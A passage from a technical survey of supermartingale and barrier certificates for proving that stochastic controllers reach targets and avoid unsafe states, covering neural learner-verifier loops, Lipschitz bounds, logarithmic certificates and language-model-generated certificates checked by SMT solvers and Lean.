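The definition reduces to an ordinary stochastic barrier function when the target is empty and ε = 0, and to a ranking supermartingale when there is no unsafe set and the fall is required everywhere outside the target. To test whether it helps to handle reaching the target and avoiding the unsafe set together, Žikelić and colleagues compared the combined certificate with a baseline in which they trained a ranking supermartingale and then calculated the safety level it provided. On a noisy inverted pendulum, the baseline certified a success probability of 47.9%, against 92.1% for the combined certificate. On a collision-avoidance task, the baseline failed, while the combined method certified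 90.4%. The combined method adjusted the controller along with the certificate, so differences between the controllers may account for part of the gap.

### Requirements that never end

Some requirements concern an entire infinite run, such as "if requests recur for ever, so do responses". Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements, with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". An algorithm can translate any formula in this logic into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the run and tracks progress. The automaton has a list of Streett pairs (A, B), each of which requires that if the run visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often. In the example, A contains the states with an unanswered request, and B contains the states in which the system responds.

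A Streett supermartingale proves that a system meets one such pair with probability 1. In the definition that Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, use, the engineer supplies a set I and a nonnegative function W on it such that:

- With probability 1, the system starts in I and never leaves it.
- At states of I in A but not in B, the expected value of W falls by at least a fixed ε > 0.
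- At states of I outside both A and B, the expected value of W does not rise.

W can rise on average only at states in B, where it may jump to any finite value. Each visit to A without a response lowers W by at least ε on average. If the system stopped visiting B at some step, the expected number of further visits to A would be at most W/ε, where W is its finite value at that step. So with probability 1, if there are infinitely many requests, there are also infinitely many responses.

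Suppose a server is always idle, waiting to answer a request, or responding. A request arrives with probability 0.3 at each idle step, and the server responds to a pending request with probability 0.2 at each step. Let W be 5 in the idle and pending states and 0 in the responding state. W stays at 5 after an idle step, and its expected value after a pending step is 0.8 × 5 = 4, a fall of 1. All the conditions hold, so the server eventually answers every request with probability 1.

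For a full formula, the engineer adds the automaton's state to the system's state and finds one function W for each pair (A, B). If A contains every state and B is the target, W must fall by ε everywhere outside the target, which is the ranking condition again.

The definition only covers requirements that hold with probability 1. Under Gaussian noise, no bounded set I of lane positions can satisfy its first condition, so an engineer cannot use it to combine "always stay in the lane" with other requirements. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, by Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, and *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-Regular Verification and Control*, by Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, both from 2025, provide bounds below 1. One way to get such a bound is to let I be a set that the system is unlikely to leave. If a barrier function shows that the system stays in I with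 probability at least 0.99, and W meets its conditions inside I, then the system meets the requirement with probability at least 0.99.

Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, also credits the first of these papers with a completeness result, meaning that a suitable certificate must exist. The proof uses Lévy's 0–1 law, which implies that as a run continues, the probability that it meets the requirement, given everything seen so far, tends to 1 if the run meets it and to 0 if it does not.

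Reinforcement learning may already produce something close to a Streett supermartingale. The value function of a policy gives the expected total reward from each state, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for some discount γ below 1. Abate, Contro and colleagues assign a reward of 1 to every step the system spends in B, or in a state from which it will never visit A or B again, and call the resulting value function V. If the policy meets the requirement with probability 1, and the expected wait for a reward from any state in A is at most a constant H, then W = 1/(1 − γ) − V is a Streett supermartingale with ε = (1 − γ)γ^(H−1). For γ = 0.99 and H = 100, ε is about 0.004.

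The theorem covers continuous state spaces, but the experiments used a small grid world where the team could compute the value function exactly. A neural network's estimate of V may be wrong by more than 0.004, so someone would still have to check that the resulting W meets the conditions.

### Comparing the reach-avoid conditions

The reach-avoid supermartingale is one of several certificates for the same requirement. Cao and colleagues, including Žikelić and Bai Xue, who had worked on competing conditions, compared five of these certificates for unlimited horizons. In the table, V is high where failure is likely, and h is high where success is likely. Both h and h₁ must be at least p at initial states, at most 1 on the target, and at most 0 at unsafe states.

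| Condition | One-step requirement | Needs a set the system never leaves | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier plus ranking function | The barrier does not rise on average in the safe set, and a second function falls by ε until the target | No | Yes |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale | V falls by ε on average | Yes | No |
| Multiplicative version | V falls by a fixed share on average | Yes | No |
| Discounted condition | h(x) ≤ λE[h(next state)], with λ < 1 | No | Once λ is fixed |
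| Paired condition | h₁ does not fall on average, and h₁(x) ≤ E[h₂(next state)] − h₂(x), with h₂ bounded | No | Yes |

The barrier-plus-ranking condition is the most restrictive because it requires a positive probability of staying safe for ever, including after the system reaches its target. For the lane-keeping car under Gaussian noise, that probability is zero, so this condition cannot certify the car, even though 100x² certifies a 99% chance of getting back to the centre.

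With suitable constants, the additive supermartingale can serve as the multiplicative one, and vice versa. Both theorems assume a set that the system never leaves, whatever the noise does. With Gaussian noise, only the whole space qualifies. If an engineer defines V on a smaller region that the system can leave, the expected next value of V is undefined near the edge. Cao and colleagues fix this by also requiring V ≥ 1/(1 − p) everywhere outside the region. The other conditions in the table need V or h only on the safe set and the states reachable from it in one step.

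In the discounted condition, the factor λ prevents a run that wanders for ever from counting as a success. Applying the inequality n times multiplies the contribution of the runs still wandering by λ^n, and because h is bounded, that contribution shrinks to zero. Only runs that have reached the target can make a lasting positive contribution, so h at the start is at most the probability of reaching the target. The paired condition achieves the same with h₂, which must rise by at least h₁ on average at each step outside the target but can't keep rising for ever because it is bounded.

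If V is a reach-avoid supermartingale, then h = 1 − (1 − p)V meets a version of the discounted condition that needs checking only where h is at least zero, so this version certifies at least as many systems as reach-avoid supermartingales do. Similarly, if a system has a barrier-plus-ranking pair, 1 minus the barrier meets a looser condition that requires only one function.

If the conditions are convex, semidefinite programming, the optimisation method behind sum-of-squares searches, can look for polynomial certificates directly. The supermartingale conditions are not convex, because the region where V must decrease depends on V itself.

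The team tested the conditions on four systems with two state variables each. Semidefinite programming found certificates for all three polynomial systems under the discounted and paired conditions, in under 20 seconds a run. Barrier plus ranking failed on the first system at every threshold tried. On the second, a model of predators and prey, it failed to certify a threshold of 60% with polynomials of degree 8 but certified 85% with degree 10. The system therefore also met the 60% threshold, and the degree 8 search failed because its set of functions was too limited.

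The learning experiments trained small neural networks as certificates, with up to ten rounds of correction. Training produced no certificate for the first two systems, although semidefinite programming had solved both. On the third, taken from Žikelić and colleagues, networks with hidden layers of four units certified 80% under the discounted condition but not under either supermartingale condition. The paired condition also certified 80%, with four units per layer for h₁ and eight for h₂. With eight units per layer, the supermartingale conditions succeeded too, and took less time than the paired condition. The fourth system contains a sine, which rules out the polynomial search, but the networks succeeded under both the discounted and paired conditions.

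These results fit the theory, but tests on four small systems can't show which condition works best with a large network. Cao and colleagues found that running times varied considerably and that no condition was always the fastest.

### When a certificate has to exist

The true probability of failure is itself a valid certificate, and dynamic programming can compute it. Let F_k(x) be the probability of failure within k steps from state x. F₀ is 1 at unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. At every safe state, F_k(x) is the expected value of F_(k−1) at the next state. One can start from F₀ and work backwards through the horizon.

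Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) show in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that a barrier function approximates this calculation. A c-martingale B satisfies B(x) + ck ≥ F_k(x) for every k, so it bounds the whole sequence of functions F_k with a single function plus a term that grows linearly in k. This explains much of the bound's looseness.

Finite abstraction instead approximates the same calculation by dividing the state space into cells, bounding the probability of moving from each cell to every other, and running dynamic programming on the cells. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that abstraction can get arbitrarily close to the best possible bound, whereas barrier methods do not have this property in general. But the computation required grows steeply with the number of state variables. With 100 intervals per variable, three variables give a million cells and six give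 a trillion.

The certificate can also change from step to step, so that it follows F_k more closely. In *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate*, Chen, Li and Yin (2025) derive finite-horizon certificates for safety and reach-avoid requirements from dynamic programming. In *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) use a separate polynomial for every step. They estimate that for N steps this multiplies the worst-case computation for the search by (N + 1)³, or about a million when N is 100. Simpler polynomials are often enough, however, because each one only has to fit one step.

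Dynamic programming also explains why the discounted condition is complete for a single initial state. Let T be the number of steps a run takes to reach the target safely, and let h(x) be the average of λ^T from state x, counting unsuccessful runs as zero. This h meets the discounted condition exactly. As λ approaches 1, h(x) approaches the true probability of success, so if that probability is greater than p, some λ below 1 makes h(x) at least p. For the car, which needs about three steps, λ = 0.99 gives about 0.97, so certifying 99% requires a λ closer to 1.

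A certificate for a set of initial states is a single function that must work for every state in the set. Cao and colleagues left open whether such a function always exists. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, reports that later work showed one exists for any closed and bounded set of initial states if the probability of success exceeds p by some fixed margin throughout the set. But that certificate may be discontinuous, and polynomials and ordinary neural networks cannot represent a discontinuous function exactly.

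Xue therefore uses a different condition and proves that a continuous certificate exists, and then that a polynomial one does too. If the system is polynomial, a sum-of-squares search will find a certificate once the degree is high enough.

Xue's theorem makes two assumptions about the noise. The distance the system can move in one step must be bounded, which excludes Gaussian noise unless it is truncated. The noise must also spread out the next state enough that any region of tiny volume has a tiny probability. Many machines don't meet this second assumption. If gusts disturb only a car's heading, and its next position follows exactly from its present position and heading, the possible next states lie on a curve, which has no volume. Such a system may still have a polynomial certificate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

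Even when a completeness result guarantees that a certificate exists, the engineer still has to find it. A polynomial of degree 16 has 153 coefficients in two variables and more than 5.3 million in ten variables. A neural network of fixed size may be unable to represent any valid certificate, and even if it can, training may not find one. A search may therefore fail because the system is unsafe, because the threshold is too close to the true probability, or because the search method is too weak.

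An engineer needs a different proof to show that a system violates its requirement. Cao and colleagues reverse the inequalities of the paired condition to certify an upper bound on the probability of success. If that bound is below the required probability, the system violates its requirement.

### Conditions that prove too little

A certificate is valid evidence only if the theorem linking its conditions to safety is correct, and some published theorems of this kind have been wrong. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) made the claim of permanent safety that So and colleagues refuted with Brownian motion. A control barrier function is a margin h, positive inside the safe set, for which the controller can always find an action that keeps the margin from shrinking too fast. The claim concerns zero control barrier functions, for which μ, the average rate of change of h,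 must be at least −h.

The faulty step was an induction over crossing times that need not cover the whole future, and the published proof for reciprocal barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the edge of the safe set, relied on it too. So and colleagues could neither complete that argument nor find a counterexample, so they proved the result by another method. By taking the reciprocal of h, they then obtained a corrected condition for the zero version:

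μ ≥ σ²/h − h²a(h).

Here σ is the strength of the noise in h, and a is an increasing function with a(0) = 0. The original condition had no term like σ²/h. With σ = 1 and a margin of 0.01, the corrected condition requires a drift of about 100 away from the edge, whereas the original allowed a drift of 0.01 towards it. The corrected condition is stronger than necessary, since a drift of σ²/(2h) away from the edge is enough to keep the margin from ever reaching zero.

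A similar gap affects a result by Mazouz and colleagues. Besides their time-varying certificates, they offer a simpler one that uses a single nonnegative function R for all steps. Without the optional slack terms, R must be at least γ at initial states, at most 1 on the target and 0 at unsafe states, and must not decrease on average anywhere else. They conclude that the system reaches the target safely with probability at least γ.

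A parked car is a counterexample to the theorem. Let R be 1 where the car is parked and drop smoothly to 0 before the edge of the lane. The car never moves, so the value of R at its position stays constant and every condition holds with γ = 1. The theorem then implies that the car is certain to reach the target, but it never does.

The proof's first step is wrong because a car outside the target with no time steps left has no chance of success, yet R may be positive there. The time-varying theorem includes a condition that rules this out, but the simpler one omits it. Mazouz and colleagues also describe the reach-avoid supermartingale as a special case of their simpler certificate. That supermartingale is sound because its value must fall by a fixed ε, which cannot happen while the car is parked. Cao and colleagues state nearly the same single-function condition but also assume that the system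 cannot stay in the safe set for ever without reaching the target.

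## Training neural networks as certificates

An engineer who has chosen a sound condition still has to find a function that meets it. Sum-of-squares optimisation finds polynomial certificates for small systems, but the problem grows quickly because the software has to handle B at the next state as well as the current one. If the dynamics have degree 3 and B has degree 8, then B at the next state has degree 24. With six state variables, writing a polynomial of that degree as a sum of squares takes a matrix with 18,564 rows and about 170 million unknowns. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) notes that these methods typically handle only low-degree polynomials. They also do not apply directly to a neural controller, which is generally not a polynomial.

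Another way to find a certificate is to guess a function, check it, and use the errors to improve the guess. Abate traces this method, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, to research on writing software automatically. The guess can come from an unreliable source, such as a half-trained neural network, because the proof depends only on the check.

### The learner-verifier loop

Žikelić and colleagues built such a loop for reach-avoid supermartingales, which bound the probability of reaching a target without first becoming unsafe. The engineer supplies the dynamics f, the noise distribution, the initial, target and unsafe sets, and the required probability p. The state space must be bounded, and the engineer must know a Lipschitz constant for f, an upper limit on how fast its output can change with its input. The policy π and the candidate certificate V are separate neural networks.

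Training two networks together from scratch tends to be unstable, so the algorithm trains the policy first. It uses proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method, with a reward of 1 for each step in the target and −1 for each step in the unsafe set. It then lays a grid over the state space and collects three groups of grid points, those in the initial set, those in the unsafe set and those outside the target.

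The learner trains V to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the candidate breaks the conditions at these points. The last layer of V can only output positive numbers, so the first condition, V ≥ 0, holds automatically. Each of the other three conditions has its own term:

- **Initial:** the largest value of max(V(x) − 1, 0) over the initial points.
- **Unsafe:** the largest value of max(1/(1 − p) − V(x), 0) over the unsafe points.
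- **Expected decrease:** the average of max(m(x) − V(x) + τK, 0) over the points outside the target, where m(x) is the mean of V over a sample of random next states.

In the last term, τ is the grid spacing and K depends on the Lipschitz constants of f, π and V. The margin τK makes the required decrease in V at the grid points larger than in the condition itself, so that V also decreases at the states between them.

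Suppose p is 0.99 for the lane-keeping car, so V must be at least 100 at unsafe states. If an early candidate reaches 1.3 at its worst initial point and 80 at its worst unsafe point, the first two terms are 0.3 and 20. Suppose also that V is 25 at an offset of 0.5, the sampled next values average 24.8, and the margin is 0.5. That point then adds 24.8 − 25 + 0.5 = 0.3 to the sum used to compute the third term. V falls there by 0.2 on average, which is less than the 0.5 margin needed to cover the neighbouring states.

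The controller affects the third term through the next states, so training can lower the loss either by reshaping V or by changing the controller's actions so that the car moves to states where V is lower. Another term penalises large Lipschitz constants in both networks, because smoother networks need a smaller margin and let the verifier use a coarser grid. An auxiliary term favours functions V whose lowest point is inside the target.

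A loss of zero does not prove that the conditions hold everywhere, because the learner checks only finitely many points and estimates each expected value with a sample average. The verifier computes guaranteed bounds on the expected values and uses them to check the conditions over the whole state space. If every check passes, the algorithm returns the policy with a proof that it succeeds with probability at least p. If any check fails, the verifier adds the points where it failed to the learner's lists, the learner retrains both networks, and the next check uses a finer grid.

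The finer grid matters because some counterexamples are spurious, meaning that V meets the condition throughout the cell but the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it. *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy* (Zikelic, 2025) describes refining only the cells with spurious counterexamples. Refining the whole grid takes far more computation as the number of state variables grows, because halving the spacing multiplies the number of cells by four with two variables and by 1,024 with ten.

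The loop ends with a proof or runs out of time, in which case it returns "unknown".

An "unknown" result does not show that the controller is unsafe. A counterexample is a state where the candidate V breaks, or might break, a condition, not a run in which the car leaves its lane. For example, the function x² breaks the strict one-step condition at the exact centre of the lane, the safest place for the car. In a safety case, "unknown" leaves the claim without this piece of evidence. An assessor would need separate evidence, such as simulated failures, to show that the controller is dangerous.

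### What the first experiments certified

When this work appeared in 2022, no other method gave reach-avoid guarantees without a time limit for general nonlinear stochastic systems. The experiments were small, covering three tasks with two state variables each: a linear system with limits on the control action, a noisy inverted pendulum, and a collision-avoidance task with two obstacles. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run had a three-hour limit. Žikelić and colleagues tried several values of p and reported the highest that the loop could prove.

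The simpler method in the table is the baseline, which trains a ranking supermartingale without regard to safety. A second experiment tested whether the loop could repair a weak policy, one initially trained for 20 iterations instead of 100. The loop then trained either V alone or both V and the policy.

| Task | Simpler method | Full loop | Weak policy, held fixed | Weak policy, retrained with V |
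|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% | Failed after 10 rounds | 96.7% after 4 rounds |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | Failed after 7 rounds | Failed after 7 rounds |
| Collision avoidance | Failed | 90.4% | Failed after 9 rounds | 80.9% after 3 rounds |

The full loop did better on every task, but its proofs only limit the failure probability to about 7% to 10%. Those limits required V to be only 10 to 15 times larger in the unsafe states than in the initial states, whereas a limit of one failure in a million would require it to be a million times larger.

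Much of the remaining gap probably comes from loose bounds in the proofs. In the linear task, every initial state lies within 0.05 of the target, the nearest unsafe state is 1.15 away, and the noise moves each variable by at most 0.01 per step. A controller that pushes the state toward the target should almost never fail, yet the best proof in the main experiment shows only that the probability of failure is at most one in fifteen.

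On the same task, the loop certified 96.7% when it started from the weak policy but only 93.3% when it started from the better-trained one. The certified figure depends on the search as well as on how safe the final controller is, so it is a poor way to rank two controllers.

Later work has tried to extend the method to harder tasks, and Zikelic lists scalability as work in progress. One approach splits a long task, such as crossing a simulated nine-room building, into stages, each with its own policy and certificate. If every stage ends in a state where the next can begin, the success probabilities multiply. Eight stages certified at 99% each would give an overall success probability of about 92%.

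### Certifying a controller that someone else has trained

An assessor given a finished controller can only use the version of the loop that holds the policy fixed, which failed on all three tasks. Retraining the policy and certificate together succeeded on two. Žikelić and colleagues conclude that policies trained by reinforcement learning need correction before they can be guaranteed, even when the reward encodes the specification. The pendulum result suggests that this correction works only if the initial policy is already reasonable.

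The fixed-policy failures are weaker evidence against outside certification than they look, because the comparison does not distinguish an unsafe policy from a safe one that is hard to certify. These policies had received a fifth of the usual training and may have been unsafe, in which case there was nothing to prove. Certification of a fixed controller can also succeed. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) proved a 95% success probability for a pendulum controller that another team had trained.

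A network trained without certification in mind may be hard to certify for reasons unrelated to safety. If its actions change sharply between nearby states, its Lipschitz constant is large, the margin τK grows, and the verifier needs a finer grid. The loop discourages such networks during training, but an assessor given a finished network cannot smooth it without changing the controller being assessed.

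If the developer agrees to a repair, the result is a different controller. The loss has no term for speed, comfort or anything else the original reward may have included, so the controller's performance can get worse while the loop improves the certificate.

It therefore makes sense for the developer to search for a certificate during training and hand it over with the controller. The assessor then only has to run the verifier on the two networks and the stated model, and avoids the training and most of the failed attempts. How hard the certificate was to find does not affect its validity.

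### Building the conditions into training

In the learner-verifier loop, the learner's loss only approximates the verifier's check. Kong and colleagues close this gap for stochastic differential equations by training on guaranteed bounds from the start. V must meet the same initial and unsafe conditions as in the loop, but the expected-decrease condition becomes a requirement that V's generator be negative outside the target and unsafe sets.

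The method divides the state space into cells and uses interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through a network, to compute guaranteed bounds on V and its generator in each cell. The loss is the sum over all cells of the worst violation those bounds allow. If the loss is zero, no state in any cell can violate a condition, so the trained network is a valid certificate and needs no separate search for counterexamples.

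Conversely, if a network meets all the conditions by a margin, and the computed bounds tighten as the cells shrink, its loss tends to zero. Training may still fail to find such a network.

The generator contains second derivatives, so V cannot use the network units that Žikelić and colleagues used, whose output, max(0, z), has a kink at zero. Kong and colleagues use the chain rule to write the generator as a second network that shares V's parameters, and bound its output in the same way. To save computation, the algorithm splits only the worst cells and merges neighbouring cells that pass by a wide margin.

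The scaling tests used geometric Brownian motion, a model in which the noise grows with the state and variables can be added without changing the structure. All the proofs were for a 95% success probability. The new method took about 11 minutes with three variables, 71 minutes with four and nearly 32 hours with five. An earlier method by Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina handled the two-variable model but ran out of memory with three variables. On the pendulum, the new method used less than a fifth as many cells as the earlier one but took over three times as long.

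The method can also train the controller. Kong and colleagues used it to guarantee at least a 95% probability of success for a pendulum, a two-variable geometric Brownian motion, a noisy version of the chaotic Lorenz system, and a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft moving from near-hover to forward flight. The computation for the aircraft took almost 23 hours. No simulated run of these controllers failed, so the true probabilities of success may be well above 95%.

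When the algorithm reaches its computing limit, it returns "UNSAT", which here means only that it did not find a solution, so the result is equivalent to "unknown". In logic, "UNSAT" means that no solution exists, so a reader of a safety case could easily mistake the result for a proof that the system is unsafe.

For larger systems, a second method needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. It fixes all of V except the last layer, samples states at random, and uses linear programming to choose the last layer's weights so that the conditions hold at every sample. With a million samples, this took 94 seconds for ten variables and gave a success probability of 0.999994. But the guarantee is only probably approximately correct (PAC). With confidence of at least 1 − 10⁻⁹ over the draw of the samples, the conditions hold everywhere except on a set with at most 0.013% of the sampling probability.

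The figure of 0.999994 follows only if the conditions also hold on that remaining set. If the samples are uniform, the set could be a ten-dimensional cube with 0.013% of the domain's volume and sides 41% as long as the domain's. The system could pass through such a region on most of its runs without violating the guarantee. Someone would still have to check the conditions there before using the figure as a bound on failure.

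### Using a value function as the certificate

Abate and colleagues proved that a policy's value function can yield a Streett supermartingale for a pair (A, B), such as open requests and responses. Their first reward design requires identifying the states from which the system will never visit A or B again. These states depend on the policy, and computing them is generally unrealistic. If the requirement is simply to visit B infinitely often, there are no such states to compute.

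A second reward design needs only the specification. It gives a reward r in B, assigns a penalty q at states of A outside B, and gives zero elsewhere. It discounts future rewards by a factor γ only at steps with a reward or penalty. The certificate is W = r/(1 − γ) − V, where V is the resulting value function.

The theorem assumes that the expected number of visits to A before the system reaches B is at most some constant H from every state in the supporting set, a set that the system never leaves. It also requires

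r/q ≥ (1/γ^(H+1) − 1)/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99, the reward must be at least 8.4 times the penalty if H is 7, and about 176 times if H is 100, so the engineer needs a rough estimate of H before choosing the rewards. A wrong estimate cannot produce a false proof, because W is a valid certificate if it meets the supermartingale conditions, which anyone can check directly.

So far the tests cover only a 20 by 20 grid, in which a move goes in the intended direction two thirds of the time and slips sideways otherwise. For each of eight requirements, the tests used one policy that meets it with probability 1 and one that does not, and checked the conditions at every state the policy could reach. All eight good policies gave valid certificates and none of the bad ones did, in agreement with PRISM, an established program for verifying finite probabilistic models. One of the bad policies met its requirement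 83% of the time and another only 2%, but this kind of certificate does not distinguish between them, because it only covers requirements that hold with probability 1.

On a finite grid, PRISM already settles the question, so the method would be most useful in continuous spaces. There, a neural network would have to approximate the value function from sampled runs, and Abate and colleagues do not establish how much error the certificate can tolerate. The engineer also has to find the supporting set, and a program cannot list every reachable state as it could on the grid. In the second design, many steps carry no discount, so the standard argument that value estimates converge does not apply directly. If a check then fails, the fault may lie in the policy or only in the estimate of its value.

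### Asking a language model for a certificate

A language model can also propose certificates, usually as short formulas. Taheri and colleagues assembled 100 systems with one to eight state variables, 68 of which also needed a controller. Their framework gives the model a similar solved problem as an example and tests its proposal at 5,000 random points. It sends proposals that pass to SMT solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of formulas. If a solver proves that no state violates a condition, the condition holds. If it finds a violation, the framework returns it to the model, which tries again.

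With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems and ChatGPT-4o solved 17. With the full framework, they solved 90 and 46. Both models are now well out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

Some of the problems are easy, however. In one published example, the state shrinks by a factor of 100 at every step, so almost any bowl-shaped function works as a certificate. In another, each of the four state variables has its own unbounded control input. When a solver cannot handle functions such as sines, the framework replaces them with polynomial approximations. A proof about the approximation covers the original system only if someone has also bounded the approximation error.

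*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses several of these weaknesses. Its benchmark has 105 problems, including 25 with at least five state variables and some with limits on the controls. Every condition is stated exactly. When the SMT solvers cannot settle a condition, a language model writes a proof in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step. The model can write only the proof, not change the statement, and an audit rejects proofs with gaps or added axioms.

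In one example with two variables, the model generated the barrier 1 − x₁² − x₂² and a controller. SMT solvers proved three of the four conditions but timed out on the last, which contained a cosine. Lean rejected two attempted proofs and accepted the third.

The framework verified certificates for 81 problems, or 77%, compared with 60% for a single proposal without feedback. SMT solvers alone left 22 of the 81 certificates unresolved. Many of the problems come from published papers, so a model's training data may have included some of the answers. This makes the success rate a less reliable guide to performance on new problems, but it does not weaken the proofs.

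*LLM2Cert* classifies candidates as verified, rejected or unresolved. "Rejected" means a counterexample has ruled out the proposed certificate or controller, not that the system is unsafe.

Neither benchmark includes random disturbances, and the controllers the models propose are formulas rather than trained networks. Certifying a learned controller under noise with the same approach would require proving conditions on expected values and handling thousands of network weights in every formula.

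## Checking that a neural certificate is valid

A candidate certificate V can have zero training loss and still break a condition at states the learner did not check. If V breaks a condition on 0.1% of the state space, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 states drawn at random will all fall outside that region.

The learner's sampled disturbances can also leave out rare events. Suppose the only noise acting on the lane-keeping car is a jolt of 1.1 metres about once in 12,000 steps. For V(x) = 100x², the jolts add 0.01 to the expected next value at every offset, but a sample of 100 disturbances has a more than 99% chance of containing no jolts. Without a jolt in the sample, V appears to fall at an offset of one centimetre, although its expected value rises there.

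Sampling can also make a valid certificate look invalid. Žikelić and colleagues point out that its loss can stay above zero because sample averages fluctuate. The verifier has to determine whether the certificate is valid, unless the loss itself consists of guaranteed bounds, as in the method of Kong and colleagues.

### From grid points to every state

The verifier tests a stricter inequality at each point of a grid, with enough margin to cover the states around that point. Let x be any state within a distance τ of a grid point, where distance is the sum of the differences in each variable. Let L_π, L_f and L_V be Lipschitz constants of the policy, the dynamics and the certificate. For the same disturbance:

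- The actions chosen at x and at the grid point differ by at most L_π τ.
- The next states differ by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, because both the state and the action have changed.
- The values of V at the next states differ by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)τ.
- The values of V at the present states differ by at most L_V τ.

Adding the last two gives a total error of τK, where K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1). The verifier therefore checks at each grid point that

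E[V(next state)] < V(grid point) − τK.

If this holds, V also falls on average at every state within τ of the grid point. The grid has finitely many points, so the smallest surplus among them provides the fixed decrease ε that a reach-avoid supermartingale requires. The initial and unsafe conditions involve no next state, so the verifier bounds V directly over each grid cell.

In the car example, the next offset is x + u + w and the controller chooses u = −0.5x, so L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5. The steepest slope of 100x² between −1 and 1 is 200, so K = 200 × 2.5 = 500. At the edge of the 2-centimetre target, V falls by only 0.02 on average, so τ must be below 0.04 millimetres. A uniform grid that fine needs 25,000 points to cover the two-metre range. At an offset of half a metre, V falls by almost 19 on average, so τ can be nearly four centimetres. If the grid spacing varies with the average fall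 in V, about 400 points are enough.

K is also larger than it needs to be. The controller's action cancels half of any difference in offset, but multiplying Lipschitz constants loses their signs, so the bound has to cover the case where the action adds to the difference. The bound on the difference between next offsets is therefore 1.5 times the original difference, when the true factor is 0.5.

### Bounding the average over the noise

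The left side of the inequality is an average over all disturbances, and no formula gives this average for a general neural network. The verifier instead divides the range of disturbances into slices. For each slice, it uses interval bound propagation to find an upper limit on V at the next state and multiplies that limit by the slice's probability. The sum of these products can't be lower than the true average.

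Suppose the car's offset is 3 centimetres and its Gaussian noise is cut off at 5 centimetres in either direction. V is 0.09 there, and its true expected next value is 0.0325. With a single slice covering the whole noise range, the next offset lies anywhere between −3.5 and 6.5 centimetres, so the upper bound on the expected value is 0.42 and the check fails because this exceeds 0.09. Dividing the range into ten one-centimetre slices lowers the bound to 0.051. The check then passes, with 0.039 left over for the margin τK.

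More slices give a tighter bound but require more computation at every grid point. With ten slices per noise variable, each grid point needs 1,000 evaluations for three variables and a million for six. The version that Žikelić and colleagues describe also requires the noise to be bounded or to consist of independent variables, so that the program can calculate the probability of each slice.

### Dimension and steepness

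A grid with 1,000 cells per axis has a million cells for two state variables and 10^18 for six. A computer checking a billion cells a second would need about 32 years for the larger grid, and longer if the noise also had to be split.

High probabilities also require a very fine grid at the initial states, however safe the controller is. For a probability of 0.999999, a reach-avoid supermartingale V has to rise by 999,999 between the initial and unsafe sets. If the two sets are a metre apart, its Lipschitz constant K is at least 999,999 per metre. At an initial state, V is at most 1 and its expected next value cannot be negative, so the inequality can hold only if τK is below 1. The grid points there must therefore lie within about a thousandth of a millimetre of the states they cover.

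Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, address the second problem by training the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. It must be at most 0 at initial states and at least ln(1/(1 − p)) at unsafe ones. For p = 0.999999 the climb is about 13.8. The decrease condition becomes

ln E[exp(V(next state))] ≤ V(x) − ε.

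If V meets these conditions, exp(V) is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, so the same theorem gives the guarantee. The benefit is in checking states between grid points. A change of τK in V multiplies exp(V) by at most e^(τK), so the margin scales with the local value of exp(V), whereas a direct check of exp(V) has to use its steepest slope anywhere in the state space.

Suppose that p = 0.9999, V = 5 at some grid point, K = 20 for the logarithmic network and τ = 0.001. With the direct check, the verifier must show that the expected value of exp(V) is below −51.6, which is impossible because exp(V) is always positive. With the logarithmic check, it only has to show that the expected value is below 145.5. To get the same limit from the direct check, the verifier would need a grid 68 times finer along each axis, or about 4,600 times as many cells in two dimensions.

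For the same network V, the decrease condition is harder to meet in logarithmic form than as a condition on E[V], because ln E[exp(V)] is at least E[V] by Jensen's inequality. Badings and colleagues also argue that the logarithmic form is easier to meet, but the inequality implies the opposite. In the experiments, the smaller climb and the better margin more than make up for the harder condition.

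### Tighter Lipschitz bounds

The second improvement is a better estimate of each network's Lipschitz constant. Computing the smallest valid constant is intractable for large networks, so earlier verifiers multiplied together a bound for each layer. This overestimates the constant when no single input can produce the worst case in every layer.

Badings and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that computes ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Changing x₁ by 1 changes the inputs to the two hidden units by 4 and 1, a total of 5. The largest output weight is 2, so the layer-by-layer bound is 5 × 2 = 10. But the unit whose input changes by 4 has an output weight of 1, so multiplying each change by its own output weight gives a bound of 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6.

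The next step uses the identity ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. In the linear half, the program can multiply the layers' matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative effects cancel. That half then has a bound of 2, and averaging it with 6 gives 4. This is the true Lipschitz constant, which the network attains when only its first unit is active.

The calculation takes 0.2 seconds on the networks in the experiments. LipBaB, a competing program that improves its bound as it runs, returned its first bound after half a second, and that bound was on average 40% larger. LipBaB usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a smaller bound than the faster method. A typical run calls the verifier three to ten times, for about 20 seconds each, so waiting for LipBaB would probably take more time than it saved.

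### What the logarithmic certificates achieved

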